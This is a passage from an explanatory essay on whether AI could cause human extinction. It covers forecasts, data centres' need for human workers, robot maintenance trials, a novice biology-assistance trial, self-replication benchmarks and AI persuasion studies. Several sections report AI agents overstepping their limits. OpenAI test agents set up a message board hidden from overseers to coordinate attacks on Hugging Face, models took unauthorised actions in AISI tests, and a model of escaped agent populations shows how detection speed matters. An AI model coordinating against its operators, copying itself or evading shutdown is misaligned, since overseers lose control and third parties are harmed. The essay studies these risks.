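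The more accurate participants did not agree about the long term either. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate, and the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant link between a person's accuracy and their estimates of extinction risk. More questions will resolve in 2030, but they mainly concern technology, climate and smaller disasters.

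Nobody has shown that people can forecast events like these 80 years ahead. Humanity's survival to 2100 would be only weak evidence about which group forecast better. The superforecasters' figure implies a 99.6% chance of avoiding extinction from AI, and the experts' implies 97%, so survival would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 0.996/0.97, or about 1.03.

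## What present AI systems can and cannot do without people

Researchers can test how much present AI systems do without human help, though they cannot yet test whether humanity would survive a superintelligence. Their results bear on three of the four capabilities that RAND thought an AI would need to cause extinction: controlling physical systems, persuading or deceiving people, and running without human maintainers. Some results are companies' descriptions of their own products, which deserve more caution than independent tests.

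### What a data centre needs from people

AI systems run in data centres, buildings full of computers that need electricity, cooling and repair. If everyone died tomorrow, the electricity would probably fail first. People run the power stations and keep supply on the grid equal to demand, and most backup generators have enough fuel for only a few days. A data centre connected directly to a solar farm or a hydroelectric dam might last longer, until something broke that machines couldn't repair. Individual computers would fail over the following months and years.

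Few people work in a data centre once it is built. An AI data centre typically employs 15 to 300 people, according to a Data Centre Geeks analysis cited in Information Age's *Meta's robots threaten data centre jobs*. Meta expects its $50 billion Hyperion site in Louisiana to need 7,500 workers during construction and 1,000 afterwards.

These figures leave out most of the people the computers depend on. A data centre planned in Queensland will need new generating capacity equal to a quarter of the state's power. People will have to build and run those plants, and others make the chips, pumps and cables. But if an AI could automate this wider supply chain, it might need only a small technical staff, and the mutualism that Richards and colleagues hope for would protect very few people.

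### Robots in data centres and chip factories

Meta is testing whether robots can do some of the work inside its data centres. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians*, which draws on reporting by WIRED, describes two robots, each with two arms, that Meta has been testing on cables in Iowa since June 2025. They are still slower than human technicians and work under supervision. Meta is also testing machines that switch servers off and on, or remove and refit components.

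Meta already uses simpler robots routinely. According to the technology site tbreak, one moves heavy server racks and another keeps track of equipment. Meta is also testing the second robot as an inspector, but its camera cannot tell red indicator lights from green ones, so people still have to do some of the checks.

One Meta worker told WIRED that a successful cable robot could eventually take over up to 80% of the work in some jobs, though this is a guess about a future machine. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* reports that workers complain about how long the robots spend charging, and quotes a Meta spokesman saying the country needs more skilled workers, not fewer.

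Even robots that could do 80% of repairs would leave data centres far from independent of people. Suppose each computer needs one repair a year. If nobody does the repairs that robots can't, a fifth of the working computers stop each year, and half have stopped after about three years. If robots could do 99% of repairs, half the computers would still be running after 69 years, provided that something supplied the parts. Rare and awkward repairs therefore matter most, but the trials at Meta mainly concern routine ones. Microsoft reports success in experiments with a harder task, in which one robot arm moves cables aside so that another can plug in a part, but this is still a long way from unattended use in a working data centre.

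In chip factories, robots have a longer record as inspectors. International Business Times' *Robot Dog Spot Logs 90,000 Inspections as Boston Dynamics Expands GlobalFoundries Deal* reports that two four-legged robots at a GlobalFoundries plant in Singapore have completed more than 90,000 inspections of the equipment beneath the production floors, with a success rate of 99%, though these are the companies' own figures. Jacobs's *Data centers are turning to $200,000 robot dogs to guard the facilities* describes the same kind of robot patrolling a data centre in Utah and alerting a technician when it finds an overheating power unit. GlobalFoundries plans to begin testing a humanoid robot in early 2027, partly to find out where one might be useful.

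A construction robot called DALE has gone well beyond demonstrations, but it only marks out and drills holes. According to KultureGeek's *DALE, le robot de chantier qui a déjà percé 385 000 trous*, it has drilled more than 385,000 in the concrete floors of data centres. The manufacturer supplied that number without an independent audit.

Robots are taking over more routine work, but people still deal with most problems. None of these reports describes a data centre or chip factory that ran without people for even a month.

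### Help for novices in the laboratory

An AI without robots could still do harm by helping a person. A common fear is that chatbots could enable untrained people to carry out dangerous biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this possibility. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks modelled on a procedure with both legitimate and harmful uses. About half were randomly assigned to use AI chatbots as well as the internet, and the rest to use the internet alone. The chatbots ran without their usual safety filters.

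Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could not rule out that AI cut the success rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half (95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates: 0.24 to 2.62). Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

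Other results from the trial slightly favoured AI. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. But both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn from a video than from text.

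The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a larger effect on planning. Non-experts using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a sensitive experiment, compared with people using only the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* adds that the institute's internal studies found novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI's help. The institute had not yet published most of those results, so it is hard to tell why they look more worrying than the trial's.

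Both sets of findings come from outside the AI companies. The institute belongs to the British government. Hong and colleagues received money from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that had a representative on their advisory board, but they say their funders had no authority over the design.

The trial does not show that newer models are safe. Its participants used systems from mid-2025, most had little practice using them, and AI has improved considerably since then. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate worst-case risk. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models, so the public has to rely heavily on system cards, in which developers report their own safety tests.

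Anthropic, one of the largest developers, distinguishes between help with existing weapons and help with new ones. The distinction matters for extinction because every past epidemic has left survivors. An AI that only helped people repeat known work would increase the number of possible attackers more than the worst harm any of them could do, whereas one that helped create something new might increase both.

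Even a participant who completed every task would have been very far from able to cause extinction. The researchers provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and never asked anyone to combine the tasks into a complete project. A real attacker would need to manage without that help, complete the whole project, and then reach the communities that had isolated themselves, which RAND's team found to be the hardest obstacle.

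### Copying themselves and acting without permission

An AI that people wanted to switch off might try to copy itself to other computers. The UK AI Security Institute tests some of the necessary skills separately, using simplified tasks from *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025). The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. These two did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and worst at setting up copies and keeping them running.

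A high average on separate tasks does not mean that a model could do them all in order. If it had a 60% chance at each of four steps, it would complete all four only

0.6⁴ ≈ 13%

of the time. Retries would improve its chances, but in the real world each failure might also alert somebody. The institute judged that the models of 2025 were unlikely to succeed outside controlled conditions, and had no evidence of any model attempting to copy itself without being told to.

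That reassurance has been less convincing since July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) recounts that the agents set up a message board inside OpenAI's systems, where they shared discoveries and coordinated the attacks. Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk investigated the incident for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and OpenAI also published a report. Crawley and Tanaka conclude from the incident that agents can jointly develop and pursue goals their operators did not intend, as a means of obtaining rewards.

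Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, reports that the UK AI Security Institute reviewed 122 test runs of seven models and found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, a model tried to tamper with a real software project. The institute had given the models internet access and turned off some of their safeguards, so 10 in 122 is not an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use.

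These incidents are good evidence that present systems sometimes work together against their operators' wishes, even without any grand aim, but much weaker evidence that they could survive without people. The agents ran on computers that OpenAI owned and powered, and OpenAI's staff were able to act against them once they understood what had happened. An AI that escaped to someone else's data centre would be harder to stop, but it would still need the electricity and repairs that people provide there.

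### A threshold number of cooperating agents

Crawley and Tanaka ask when a population of escaped agents would grow. They suppose that agents keep trying to gain access to more computers to run more agents, while people keep finding some agents and shutting them down. If each agent works alone, the size of the population does not affect whether it grows, because having ten times as many agents multiplies both gains and losses by ten.

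Cooperation changes this because a larger group may be more likely to succeed. Let *N* be the number of agents and *p*(*N*) the chance that a joint attempt succeeds. If each attempt takes a time *τ*, a success adds *κ* new agents for every existing one, and a share *μ* of the agents is lost in the meantime, then

*τ* d*N*/d*t* = *N*[*κp*(*N*) − *μ*].

The population grows when *p*(*N*) is greater than *μ*/*κ*. Crawley and Tanaka assume that the chance of failure falls slowly as the group grows:

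*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*₀)(*N*/*N*₀)^(−*β*),

where *p*₀ is the success rate of a tested group of *N*₀ agents and *β* measures how much cooperation helps. Setting *p*(*N*) equal to *μ*/*κ* gives

threshold = *N*₀ × [(1 − *p*₀)/(1 − *μ*/*κ*)]^(1/*β*).

A group below the threshold dwindles, and a larger group of exactly the same agents grows. This is a strong Allee effect, which in this case would protect people. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, 16 agents have a 10% chance of success but need 20% to replace their losses, and each doubling of the group cuts the chance of failure by about 2.4%. The threshold is then about 463 agents. It is extremely sensitive to the assumptions, as these variations on the example show:

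| Change to the example | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 463 |
| *β* is twice as large | 86 |
| *β* is half as large | 13,400 |
| People shut agents down 1.5 times as fast | 21,000 |

Modestly faster detection could therefore make a big difference. But a laboratory that tested only 16 agents would see a shrinking population and might wrongly conclude that any number was safe. Crawley and Tanaka recommend increasing the number of agents gradually under controlled conditions and re-estimating the threshold for each new generation of models. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published tests of groups on cybersecurity tasks included at most 16.

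Whether a threshold exists in practice depends on several of the model's assumptions: that there is no shortage of computers to take over, that a large group is no easier to detect than a small one, and that agents can divide the work without getting in one another's way. Other researchers found that success on some software tasks rose with the number of agents, up to 1,024, but those agents were not trying to increase their own numbers. Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy theory and do not claim that any present population is near a threshold.

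Their model also describes growth on computers that people keep running. A population far above the threshold could do enormous damage and might be very hard to remove, but it would shrink if the power stations stopped.

### People as an AI's hands

An AI without robots could try to persuade people to work for it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI from several companies against human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute and at universities, so the study is independent of the developers.

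In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a political proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. AI moved their views by about 13 points on average, compared with 8.3 for elite debaters and 4.7 for ordinary members of the public. The elite debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics and prepared for them. Coaching them with the same AI narrowed the gap but did not close it.

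AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

AI also persuaded people to give more to charity. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

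Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

Giving a few pence to a well-known charity is also very different from helping a machine to harm people. The participants had agreed to take part in paid studies, and nobody asked them to break the law or take a risk. An AI might not need to ask for either, since it could divide a harmful project into jobs that look harmless and pay people to do each one. If it paid well, it might need little skill at persuasion. The experiments did not test this approach.

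An AI that relied on people to run power stations and chip factories would need their help for years. It would have to persuade them again, or pay them, as the effect of each conversation wore off.
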